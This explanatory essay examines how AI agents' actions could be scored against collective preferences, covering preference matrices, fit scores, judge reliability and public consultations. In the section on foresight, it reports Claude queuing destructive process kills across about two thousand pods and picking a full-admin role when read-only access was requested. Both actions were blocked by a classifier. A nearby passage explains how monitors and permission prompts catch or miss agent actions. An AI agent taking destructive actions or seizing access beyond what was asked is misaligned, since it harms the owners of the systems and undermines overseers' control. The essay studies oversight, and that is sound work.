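# Scoring AI agents' actions against collective preferences when human review is limited

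## What is the problem when an agent has more possible actions than people can judge?

Scoring actions against collective preferences is a method for letting a large group of people steer an AI system that has far more possible actions than the group could discuss. People rate how much they want different outcomes. A model predicts the outcome of each available action, software compares the prediction with those ratings, and people look closely at only a small share of cases. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) describe the method this way in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, and they rightly call their proposals "sketches of solutions, or even hypotheses". Konya works at Remesh, whose platform gathers opinions from large groups, so he has a stake in one part of the method.

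### The basic terms

In this field, an agent is an AI system whose outputs act on the world, for example by sending messages, running code or changing a timetable. A plain chatbot only writes text for someone to read. Suppose a city lets an agent manage its evening buses, and tonight the agent could move the last bus on the hospital route from 23:10 to 23:40. That option is a candidate action until the agent picks it. Its impact is what changes in the world as a result. Nurses who finish at 23:15 get home without paying for a taxi, and a driver gets home half an hour later. People may know a good deal about the impact they want and nothing about the action. A nurse who knows she wants to get home probably has no view on how the depot should rotate its vehicles.

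The number of possible actions grows quickly because choices combine. Suppose the city has 20 evening departures and the agent can leave each one alone, move it ten minutes earlier or move it ten minutes later. That makes about 3.5 billion possible timetables (3 to the power of 20), and a resident who spent ten seconds on each would need about 1,100 years to judge them all. A sensible agent would not list them all, since most are silly or nearly identical, but someone or something has to decide which ones to drop, and that decision is already a judgement about what people want.

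Collective preferences are what the members of a group want on matters that affect them together. In the bus city, perhaps 70% of residents agree that "people who work at night should be able to get home by bus", and 45% agree that "fares should fall even if buses run less often". Each of these statements is an item. Konya and colleagues store the answers in a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, where each cell records that person's support for that item. They call it the Will matrix, though "preference matrix" is a plainer name. The table preserves disagreements because Konya and colleagues define a group's will as the set of all its members' wills, including those that conflict. Turning the table into one decision requires another rule.

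Deliberation means weighing options and their consequences before deciding. It is collective when several people do it together about a shared decision and can change their minds after hearing each other. In a well-known case, Ireland's citizens' assembly, 100 people representing the Irish population spent five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017 considering a constitutional amendment that made abortion largely illegal. They heard medical evidence and all sides of the dispute, and 64% of them came to support abortion without restrictions up to twelve weeks. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters repealed the amendment. Konya and colleagues think the closeness of the two figures suggests that the assembly was a reasonable proxy for an informed public. It is some evidence, but campaigners used the assembly's report before the referendum, so the two results are not independent.

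A collective response system is an online platform where many people submit statements and vote on each other's. In 2015 three Taiwanese ministries asked vTaiwan, a public consultation project, to work on the regulation of Uber. Taxi drivers, Uber drivers and other citizens submitted statements and voted on them on one such platform, Polis. The early votes showed two opposed camps, but as more people took part, statements emerged that both camps supported. Audrey Tang, who led the process, took the shared statements into talks with Uber and the taxi drivers, and new regulations followed.

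Among these formats, the larger ones allow less depth. Konya and colleagues estimate that a jury has about ten members and an assembly about a hundred, while a collective response system can include about ten thousand people, who never meet face to face.

### Why attention runs short

A group of ten can hear and judge everything its members propose. Konya and colleagues observe that this already fails with a few hundred participants, because the number of proposals grows with the number of people.

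The arithmetic is simple. If N participants each submit one statement, there are N × N = N² possible votes. If each participant has time for k votes, the group casts kN of them. The share of the table that anyone fills in is therefore kN / N², or k / N. With ten minutes per person and ten seconds per vote, k is 60:

| Participants | Possible votes | Votes cast | Share observed |
|---|---|---|---|
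| 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 100% |
| 600 | 360,000 | 36,000 | 10% |
| 6,000 | 36 million | 360,000 | 1% |
| 60,000 | 3.6 billion | 3.6 million | 0.1% |

Real sessions allow less time per question than this, because they cover more than one. A typical dialogue on Remesh lasts about an hour and has about 30 rounds of submitting and voting. With 300 participants, each person would have to make 9,000 judgements to vote on everything, which would take 25 hours at ten seconds per judgement.

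Konya and colleagues extend the same calculation to all of humanity. They estimate that if every person contributed one item, had a working device, and spent a year judging items nonstop, day and night, at ten seconds each, they would fill 0.04% of the table. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each person could judge 3.15 million of the 8 billion items. Filling the whole table would take more than 30 lifetimes. By then it would be out of date, because people would have been born, changed their minds and thought of new things to want.

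For some purposes, the missing 99.96% doesn't matter much. In the table above, each statement still receives 60 votes on average however large the group is, and if the platform hands out statements at random, 60 votes are enough to estimate overall support to within about 13 percentage points. But detail about particular people and small groups is lost. A minority that makes up 5% of participants casts about three of those 60 votes, too few to tell whether it objects. Platforms such as Remesh try to fill the gap with preference inference, in which a model predicts the votes that nobody cast.

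The shortage gets much worse when people have to judge an agent's actions instead of statements written by participants, because an agent can act much faster than people can write. Konya and colleagues imagine an agent that takes millions of actions per minute. If every action needed sixty votes and each vote took ten seconds, judging one million actions per minute would require ten million people voting without a break.

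### How much agents do already, and how much people check

No published figure shows an agent working at that speed, but the volume of agent activity is large. Some of the most detailed numbers come from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

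Very little of that activity reaches a person through the monitoring system. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automatic monitor checks every action before it runs. In August it analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 cases a week go to humans, which is at most one for every four million decisions. People see somewhat more than this ratio suggests, because a single case can cover many decisions and engineers also see the agents' work when they review code. But code review has its own queue, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described code review in June 2026 as the constraint inside the company.

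Outside the laboratories, the usual safeguard has been the permission prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people who have seen enough prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. The approval rate doesn't measure how many people read the prompts, and most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to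 a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so the company had a reason to want the human catch rate to look low. The testers were also working in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. That could explain a low catch rate overall, but it explains less well why the rate fell as they saw more prompts, since the stakes stayed the same. The same users reject 39% of plans when the agent shows them a plan for a whole piece of work, so people do exercise judgement when the question is rare enough and large enough to be worth it.

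So far, the discussion has covered one person checking one agent on their own behalf. When an action affects thousands of people who disagree, one person's review would not be enough, however careful.

### Why foresight runs short

Even a person who studies an action for an hour can be wrong about what it will do. Konya and colleagues give the example of someone who opposes a tax law because they think it will raise their taxes, when it would lower them. That person's vote is sincere but goes against what they want. Combining a large number of such votes would produce a result that looks certain but is wrong.

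Models also make errors of this sort, or at least act as if they do. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In another session, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped both actions. It is unclear whether the model failed to foresee the consequences or failed to give them weight, but the owner of the training jobs would have lost them in either case.

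The two shortages need different remedies. Sampling and inference can extend a limited number of votes to more actions, but they can't correct a vote based on a false belief about an action's consequences. For that, someone has to predict the action's impact more accurately than the voter did.

### The five-step loop

Konya and colleagues divide the work into five steps. In the bus city they would go like this:

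1. Learn preferences. Residents submit items about evening transport and vote on some of them.
2. List actions. The agent draws up timetables that the drivers and vehicles could actually run.
3. Predict impacts. A model estimates, for each timetable, who gets home when and at what cost.
4. Score them. Software checks how far each predicted impact fulfils or contradicts the items and weights the result by residents' support.
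5. Act. The agent puts the best-scoring timetable into effect, the world changes, and the loop starts again.

The mathematical form comes from optimal control theory, the study of how to choose actions over time to maximize some quantity, but the steps describe how institutions make decisions. In Konya and colleagues' account, a democratic government learns what people want from elections and polls, and its legislature lists possible laws and commissions studies of their effects. The legislators then assess those effects against what the public wants, and an executive carries out the choice with oversight from the courts. The United Nations does something similar with diplomats and expert bodies. A company learns what its customers want from sales and market research, then has analysts estimate what a new product would do. Konya and colleagues kept the description general so that lessons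 from governing institutions could carry over to AI.

Konya and colleagues fit reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, into the same scheme. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then favours outputs with high predicted ratings. This combines steps three and four, because people rate the output itself and no step estimates what happens in the world after someone uses it. They call this a key gap for later systems to fill.

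The steps' origin in democratic institutions is a weaker reason to trust them than it may seem. Konya and colleagues concede that democratic governments "routinely struggle" to do what their voters want. A legislature also passes only a few laws at a time, so it can hold hearings on each one, and voters can remove legislators who get it wrong. An agent with billions of options has no such pause for review between the third step and the fifth. It can follow the same order of steps, but it needs something to replace the hearings.

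The proposed substitute is to have people judge outcomes and to reuse those judgements whenever the agent compares actions. Suppose residents of the bus city rate 200 items, with 60 votes on each. At ten seconds a vote, that takes about 33 hours in total, shared among everyone who takes part, whether the agent goes on to compare ten timetables or a billion. These ratings can replace human review of each timetable only if the items cover what the timetables would change, the predictions are sound, and residents who favour an outcome still favour it when they learn how the agent would bring it about. The method assumes that these conditions hold often enough for judgements about outcomes to guide the choice among actions that nobody has judged.

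## How can an action that nobody has voted on be given a score?

To score an action from residents' votes on outcomes, software has to connect the action to an outcome and the outcome to the votes. Konya and colleagues do this by asking a language model two questions and computing a weighted sum.

### From votes to a score

The calculation starts with a weight for each item. Suppose a vote for an item counts as 1, a vote against it as −1 and indifference as 0. The weight Wⱼ of item j is the average over all N residents, where wᵢⱼ is resident i's vote on that item:

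Wⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢⱼ

If 70% of residents want night workers to be able to get home, 20% oppose this and 10% don't mind, the item's weight is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Averaging is one possible rule, and Konya and colleagues leave the choice open.

Next, a model predicts what the action would change. The example prompt in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* gives the model the agent's situation and its proposed output, and asks what impacts on the future that output would have. The answer is a short text, such as "night-shift workers book a shared van and get home within 40 minutes". A second prompt puts this text next to one item and asks for a number between −1 and 1, the fit score fⱼ. A fit of 1 means that the item follows completely from the predicted impact, −1 means that the impact contradicts it, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. The software repeats the second prompt for every item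 and adds up the results to get the score S of action a:

S(a) = Σⱼ Wⱼ fⱼ(a)

The agent takes the action with the highest score. Items that residents oppose have negative weights, so an action gains by contradicting them.

Suppose the agent in the bus city is comparing three plans against three items:

| Action | Short waits (W = 0.8) | Lower cost (W = 0.2) | Night workers get home (W = 0.5) | Score |
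|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cut night routes, add day buses | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.34 |
| B: change nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: replace night buses with on-demand vans | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.44 |

A's score is 0.72 + 0.02 − 0.40 = 0.34, and C's is 0.08 + 0.06 + 0.30 = 0.44. The agent picks the vans, although no resident has voted on them.

Konya and colleagues want the final score to lie between −1 and 1, but a plain sum can fall outside that range (here it could reach 1.5). In an appendix, they divide the sum by the number of items, which gives A about 0.11 and C about 0.15 and leaves the order unchanged.

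The same appendix shows, for a simple case with two actions and two items, that a vote for an item makes the agent more likely to choose the action that brings it about. In the bus city, if 1,000 residents vote and one of them switches from indifference to support on the night-worker item, the item's weight rises by 0.001, which raises C's score by 0.0006 and lowers A's by 0.0008. Both results take the fit scores as given. If the model gave a fit score the wrong sign, the same vote would make the agent less likely to do what the voter wanted.

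Smaller errors also matter, in proportion to the item's weight. C leads A by 0.10, so the lead disappears if C's fit with the night-worker item is 0.2 too high. Suppose the vans turn out to be unreliable and the true fit is −0.2 instead of 0.6. C's score should then have been 0.04, and the agent should have chosen A. Here the error came from a wrong prediction, but a sound prediction with a badly judged fit would have led to the same wrong choice.

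### One description in place of many futures

The weighted sum is a simplification of a more demanding formula. Let x be a possible state of the world, P(x at τ | a) the probability that the world is in that state at a future time τ if the agent takes action a now, and φ(x, w) the fit between that state and people's present preferences w. The ideal value of the action is

V(a) = Σ_τ Σₓ P(x at τ | a) φ(x, w)

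The inner sum is the expected fit at one moment, and the outer sum adds up the expected fit over all future moments. No computer could list every state of the world, so Konya and colleagues replace the distribution with one description of the impact.

Describing only an action's most likely impact leaves out how likely that impact is. Suppose C scores 0.44 if the vans are reliable, which has probability p, and 0.04 if they aren't. Its expected score is 0.04 + 0.40p, so it beats A only if p is above 0.75. If p is 0.7, C's expected score is 0.32 and A is the better choice. But a model that describes the most likely impact will describe vans that turn up, so C will score 0.44 and beat A. The description could mention that the vans "may prove unreliable", but the score would then depend on how much the scoring model deducts for "may".

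A single text also merges effects that happen at different times. The vans might run well for a year and then stop when the operator's contract ends. The ideal formula would count both periods, and Konya and colleagues suggest an optional discount for later effects. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a benefit ten years away counts for about 35% of its full value. Someone has to choose that factor, and the choice could determine which of two plans scores higher as easily as the votes could. The single text may also leave out indirect effects. If A leads the hospital to change its shifts, the model would need to predict the effects of that change too.

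An agent could recover some of this by asking for ten scenarios with probabilities, scoring each and taking the weighted average. That would help with the vans, but less with rare disasters, because fit can't go below −1. A 1% chance of the worst possible fit on the night-worker item lowers the score by only 0.005, even if it means a nurse stranded in a snowstorm.

### What the computation costs

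With 100 candidate actions and 1,000 items, the agent needs 100 impact predictions and 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 fit judgements. Ten scenarios per action would raise this to 1,000 predictions and a million fit judgements. The weights take almost no computation, since the software averages the votes only once.

Prices from a closely related task give a rough estimate of the cost. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Each model made 5,003 judgements about whether texts met written criteria. This cost 6.3 cents with a decision model called Jev, and between 29 and 325 times as much with three language models from their vendors' cheaper ranges. At those rates, 100,000 fit judgements would cost about $1.30 with Jev and between $37 and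 $410 with the others. Many of the texts in the test were essays and conversations, so judging short impact descriptions might cost less.

A city can afford that for a timetable it changes every few months, but scoring the actions of large numbers of agents would cost much more. At Jev's price, scoring a billion decisions against 1,000 items each would cost about $12.6 million, not including the cost of comparing alternatives. A billion decisions is roughly what Anthropic's internal monitor checks in a month.

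Most of the 1,000 items are unrelated to a given action, so one remedy is to retrieve only the relevant ones. Search software can turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then picks the 20 items closest to each predicted impact, which cuts the number of fit judgements from 100,000 to about 2,000. If the other 980 items are unrelated, their fits are zero and leaving them out doesn't change the score. The scores may even improve, because small errors add up when a scoring model gives many unrelated items a fit of 0.01 instead of 0. With an average weight of 0.3, 980 of these errors add 2.94 to an action's score, far more than the gap between A and C.

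The search can overlook an item that matters. For example, "Nobody should need a smartphone to get home" is a serious objection to vans that people book through an app, but the search might miss it if the description of the vans never mentions phones. An overlooked item counts as zero, and the score doesn't show that anything is missing. The agent should at least pool the items it finds for all the candidates and score every candidate against the whole pool. Otherwise an action could win because the search missed an objection to it.

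Konya and colleagues suggest instead training a model to predict the score from the description of the impact. Software would first score a sample of impacts the long way, and the new model would learn from those examples. Comparing 100 actions would then take 100 impact predictions and 100 quick scores. They suggest training on impacts because a model trained on ratings of actions is reliable only for actions like the ones people rated, while very different actions can have similar impacts. A model that predicts only the total score would go out of date whenever residents changed their minds. Predicting the separate fit scores would be safer, since these don't depend on the votes and the software could apply new weights to them.

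Cheaper judging also helps. When Rao and Callison-Burch had the language models judge all of a text's criteria in one request, two of the three models cost about 45% less. They also calculated that a decision model could answer first, pass its least confident verdicts to a language model, and match the best language model for less than half the cost. This held on seven of nine sets of texts with the decision model Jev, and on six with a second decision model.

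### Choosing by score and training on it

An agent can use the score when it acts, as in the bus example. Developers can also use the score as a reward during training, the way reinforcement learning from human feedback uses predicted human ratings. Konya and colleagues mention a variant that trains on the difference in score between two outputs. After training, the agent acts without calculating scores.

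Suppose support for getting night workers home rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A's score falls to 0.02 and C's rises to 0.68. An agent that scores its options as it acts would use the new weight for its next decision, but an agent trained on the old weight would act as before until someone retrained it. City officials could also look at the three products behind each score and see that A lost because of its effect on night workers. With a trained agent, they would have to calculate the scores separately to get this breakdown.

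Scoring actions during training is better when the agent has little time to decide. If a bus breaks down at 23:10, the agent may not have several minutes to make thousands of fit judgements. But errors in training spread further, because an agent trained with a consistently wrong scorer learns a bad habit, whereas a wrong fit judgement at run time affects only one decision.

Developers already train models on similar scores. Both *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) use a language model to check outputs against a list of criteria and turn the results into a reward. As with human feedback, the criteria apply to the output itself, not its effects in the world.

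Another option is to block any action that scores below some threshold. *Chain of Alignment* (2024), a follow-up by Konya and co-authors, proposes this, as well as using such scores in training and in checks before a model's release. Blocking is harder to get right than ranking because the scores themselves must be correct, as well as their order. In *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026), for example, a panel of language models scored party manifestos for the 2024 European Parliament election, sentence by sentence. The panel ranked the parties on environmental policy much as human experts did, but rated them as greener than the experts did. The study attributes this to the gap between what parties promise and what they do in government.

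Descriptions of an agent's plans could have the same slant, especially if the agent writes them itself. If every fit in the bus example were 0.1 too high, A and C would each gain 0.15 and C would still win. But a slightly harmful plan with a true score of −0.10 would score 0.05 and look better than changing nothing.

### How reliably a model can judge fit

The closest evidence on fit scores comes from tests in which language models judge whether a text meets a written criterion, such as "the answer tells the patient to see a doctor". These criteria usually concern the quality of an answer rather than what the public wants.

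On yes-or-no criteria, good models agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. *PRBench* (2025) measured this on 101 professional tasks using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.605 between GPT-4.1 and the experts, and 0.589 between two experts. In *LexRubric* (2026), a model agreed with three legal experts on 79% of criteria, with a kappa also of 0.589. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* reports 89% agreement on 664 criteria, but its human annotators were two of the paper's authors. The disagreement between experts shows that there is often no agreed answer to whether a text fulfils a given statement.

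Fit scores also need degrees, and the evidence here is weaker. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between models and people fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.53–0.57 when the judges could also give partial credit. The study concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity, but much of the drop may come from having an extra category. Agreement was measured with macro F1, which gives each answer category equal weight, and random guesses would score about 0.50 with two equally common categories and 0.33 with three.

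In their graded tests, Rao and Callison-Burch found that the models agreed with each other more than with the human ratings on all seven sets of texts. On one set of chatbot replies, the three main language models were right between 39% and 55% of the time, while always guessing the same level would have been right 60% of the time. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Combining several models' verdicts did no better than using the best single model. So if an agent asks five models for a fit score and gets similar answers, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models made independent errors.

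Rewriting the criteria more clearly doesn't necessarily help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clearer criteria made models agree more with each other but not with people.

Models can also score consistently higher or lower than people. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, they were stricter than human experts about whether a text met a criterion, and most of the models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested gave lower ratings than people on most of the graded sets. The manifesto panel tended to be too generous. A city couldn't assume either direction and would need residents or staff to check a sample of fits on its own items.

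#### Order and wording

The order of items in a prompt affects their scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six openly available models. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score in 58 of 60 tests. The gap between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model and the texts. On a five-step fit scale from −1 to 1, that would be between about 0.1 and 0.27. An error of 0.2 on one item is enough to erase C's lead over A, so there is good reason to be careful about judging many items in one request to save money.

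If the order in which a prompt lists the possible scores affected every action equally, the ranking of actions would stay the same. Xu and colleagues also tested this by having models rate four candidate texts per prompt, first with the scores listed from lowest to highest, and then with the ratings averaged over ten different orders. The top candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Telling the models to ignore the order made almost no difference, but giving them worked examples of the lowest and highest scores reduced the bias by about a third.

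For the models that benefited from averaging over different orders, using three orders gave about two-thirds of the possible improvement in agreement with people. This triples the number of fit judgements, to 300,000 in the standard example. None of the six models was among the strongest available in 2026, so stronger models may do better, but the bias didn't reliably shrink with model size in this test.

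Most of the six models were least biased with three or five possible scores and more biased with two or nine. That is evidence against asking for any number between −1 and 1, as the original prompt does. An agent could instead ask whether an impact clearly fulfils an item, clearly contradicts it or does neither, and score the answers as 1, −1 and 0. If a fit counts as clear only above 0.5 or below −0.5, A scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and C scores 0.5. With unreliable vans, C scores 0, so A has the higher score. This coarse scale leads to the right choice in both cases, but it would ignore a slight harm even if every resident suffered it.

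The evidence on wording is more mixed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, running each 20 times with two models. The wording changed how often the models contradicted themselves and, for several questions, which verdict they gave most often. However, ten questions is a very small sample. *JudgeSense* (2026) also describes a dispute over whether much of the sensitivity to wording in earlier studies came from how researchers extracted and matched the models' answers.

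Changing the text being judged may matter less than changing the instructions. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), models had to find the step where an AI agent went wrong. Rewriting the agent's reasoning at that step changed GPT-4.1's accuracy from 61.1% to 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6% to 58.9%, differences small enough to be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring for fit scores, since two models may describe the same impact in different words. But accuracy can stay the same while some verdicts become right and others become wrong, and an agent comparing two close options relies on individual verdicts.

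Language could also make the errors unequal. *BabelJudge* (2026) tested one small model and found that its judgements were least reliable in Swahili when the measure took account of how much the order of the answers affected them. The gap between languages may be smaller in stronger models. If a gap remains and residents write items in several languages, the agent will misjudge some groups' wishes more often than others', even though every vote has the same weight.

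## What should people be asked about?

The scores in the bus example depend on votes about outcomes. A city could also ask residents about the agent's actions, about general principles or about particular cases. The answers differ in what they let the agent score and in how much work they take to give:

| What people judge | Example | Can score | Can't score | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
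| An action | "Move the 23:10 bus to 23:40" | That action and similar ones | Unfamiliar actions | Predicting the consequences |
| An outcome | "Night workers can get home by bus" | Any action with a predictable impact | The method used, or the price | Knowing what you want |
| A principle | "Treat all districts fairly" | Any action, once someone interprets the principle | Clashes between principles | Agreeing with a general idea |
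| A case | "A driver is ill. Cancel the hospital bus or the airport bus?" | Similar cases | Situations unlike the example | Reading and weighing a scenario |

### The argument for outcomes

People can vote on whether night workers should be able to get home without forecasting anything, whereas a vote on an action can rest on a wrong forecast, as the vote against the tax law did.

Konya and colleagues see another advantage in votes on outcomes, which can also be used to judge unfamiliar actions. The item about night workers applies to vans, taxi vouchers and anything else that gets people home, but votes on timetables would be little help in judging vans.

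This moves the forecasting from residents to a model, which isn't always an improvement. A nurse might reject the 23:40 bus because the lights at her stop go off at 23:30, and the model may not have that information. Asking residents about the action itself is a good way to include such knowledge when the action is familiar and its effects are visible.

Konya and colleagues also define an item broadly. Their examples include "Keep global temperature under 15°C", the rule of conduct "Do not harm animals unnecessarily", and a virtual-reality tour of a new design for a city. Residents could therefore submit principles or rights as items, but the weighted sum would count them in the same way as any other wish.

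### How a result comes about

Suppose the agent finds a fourth plan, D, which sends buses where people are waiting by tracking residents' phones without asking them. D's fit is 0.9 with short waits, 0.4 with lower cost and 0.7 with getting night workers home. Its score is 0.72 + 0.08 + 0.35 = 1.15, far above the 0.44 for the vans.

A resident then adds the item "The city should not track people without their permission", and the votes give it a weight of 0.6. D contradicts the item completely, so its score falls by 0.6 to 0.55, which is still higher than the vans' 0.44. The item would need a weight above 0.71 to change the choice. Even if every resident supported it, giving it the maximum weight of 1, D would win again if it had one further benefit worth 0.3.

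Many people would say that a right shouldn't be traded off this way. The city could instead treat the item as a limit, so that the agent discards D before it compares scores. Someone would then have to decide which items become limits, and too many limits may leave the agent with no permissible timetable.

A limit also works only if the software detects the violation. The description of D's impact might mention only shorter waits and omit the tracking, which is part of how the plan works. The software should therefore compare items about rights and procedures with the action itself as well as with its predicted impact. This also applies to closing a bus stop overnight without warning. Residents might have accepted the closure after a consultation, even though the bus service would be the same either way.

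### What an outcome costs

The item about night workers leaves out what the buses would cost. Suppose two residents vote for it and also for low fares. One would accept a 10% rise in fares to keep the night buses, while the other wouldn't accept any rise. Their rows in the preference matrix are identical, so no rule for combining votes could recover the difference.

The simplest remedy is to state the trade-off in the item, as in "Night workers should be able to get home by bus, even if fares rise by 10%." But the fare increase depends on the plan, so the city would need several versions. It could also ask people to choose between two outcomes, which Konya and colleagues also consider. With 200 items there are 19,900 pairs, and collecting 60 votes on each pair would take about 3,300 hours, compared with 33 hours for the items alone. A city would have to pick a few pairs, ideally those where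 choosing among the agent's leading plans means choosing between the two outcomes.

### Wishes that rest on false beliefs

People want some things for their own sake and others as means to those things. Konya and colleagues give the example of someone who supports "nuclear reactors should not exist" because they believe reactors cause cancer. This person ultimately wants people not to die slow and painful deaths. An agent that scores actions against the statement about reactors will favour closing them, even if the replacement is a coal plant whose smoke kills more people.

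Konya and colleagues therefore recommend prioritizing wishes for ends over wishes for means. They suggest that a chatbot could keep asking participants why they want something until they name an end.

One drawback is that answers become more general as the questions go on. Nearly everyone would agree that people should not die painful deaths, so that item would have a weight close to 1, but it can't be used to compare two energy plans until a model predicts how many such deaths each would cause. If the model is wrong about reactors, the score reflects its mistake instead of the voter's, and the voter no longer has an item that would count against a plan to build them. People also oppose reactors for other reasons, such as nuclear waste or distrust of the operators, and a chatbot that stopped at the first answer would miss them. It seems safer to keep both the item about reactors and the one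 about painful deaths, record the reasons, and ask the person again after showing them the evidence on reactors and cancer.

### Asking about principles

The best-known public consultations about AI models have asked how a chatbot should behave rather than what should happen in the world. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process and the resulting model.

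The 1,002 participants were representative of US adults by age, gender, income and geography, except that all of them were at least somewhat familiar with generative AI. They used Polis to submit 1,127 statements, such as "AI should be respectful", and cast 38,252 votes to agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and demands the model could not meet, such as reporting illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

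From these they took the statements with the broadest support across two opinion groups, up to 95 distinct ideas, and reworded them as instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on these instructions using Constitutional AI, a method that teaches a model to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles. They trained a second model the same way on Anthropic's own list.

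The two lists shared about half their ideas. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias than the other model on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the two models scored almost the same in language and mathematics.

This is good evidence that a list written by the public can produce a usable model, but weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles. More than a year after the consultation, *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely models trained this way follow a specific principle.

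Principles also leave conflicts unresolved. Huang and colleagues supplied some statements to start the voting, including one that the AI should not say racist or sexist things and another that it should protect free speech even when content is offensive. A person can sincerely agree with both. The researchers left such trade-offs to the model and concluded that people need to give them much more thought.

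Even a single principle can lead to surprising behaviour. The public model explained why the moon landing was real when the other model refused to answer, but the public model also declined political questions more often. Huang and colleagues attribute both behaviours to the emphasis on objectivity, and some people who voted for objectivity may have wanted only one of these behaviours. More specific wording can help. *C3AI* cites an earlier finding that a few general principles are enough to make a model relatively harmless, while specific ones give finer control over its behaviour.

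The main advantage of principles is that people can read and argue about them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes this point in favour of written constitutions and against training on crowdworkers' choices, which the public can't easily interpret. It also warns that a collective constitution involves a kind of majority rule.

### Asking about cases

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from particular conversations instead. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which the best answer was a matter of opinion. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their ranking. They didn't have to read the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and OpenAI compared its rankings with the participants'.

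People agreed with the ranking model about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But the 80% is hard to interpret because the model had already learned from data on human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's even where the Spec didn't settle the question.

People miss harms when they judge cases one at a time, just as they do when they judge single outcomes. OpenAI gives the example of people who judge erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. Someone who looks at one conversation also wouldn't see a risk that appears only at scale, such as mass political persuasion.

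To turn cases into rules, OpenAI had researchers and a language model look for patterns in the disagreements. From one conversation, the researchers inferred that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But OpenAI doesn't expect the researchers' approach to keep up as the number of participants grows. The company adopted some of the proposed changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants whether the proposed rules were what they had meant.

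A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), tested how well people's reasons predict their later choices. It used criteria that the same participants had written or rated for each prompt, on a scale from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). After cleaning, the data included 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, many of which conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another called for relevant Islamic context.

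Hitzig and colleagues turned the criteria into scores and tested them on new responses to 140 of the prompts. The judges were 685 of the original participants and 297 new people. When two responses had different scores, individual judges preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The scores matched the order of the group's average ranking for about 75% of pairs. A shortened list of at most four compatible criteria per prompt did just as well as the full list.

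The scores thus matched the group better than they matched its individual members, as one would expect when members disagree. All the new responses were versions of an earlier favourite, so the differences between them may have been small and hard to judge. However, the criteria came from the same prompts as the test, and Hitzig and colleagues didn't check whether the criteria would carry over to new situations, as an agent would need them to.

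### Asking for the reasons behind a choice

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference rankings and one-line statements both leave out too much. Someone who puts career before relationships has the same ranking whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. A short statement can be read in several ways. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model instructed to be helpful could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. Edelman and colleagues also think that nobody could apply "The AI should be fun", a statement from Collective Constitutional AI, meaningfully across different situations.

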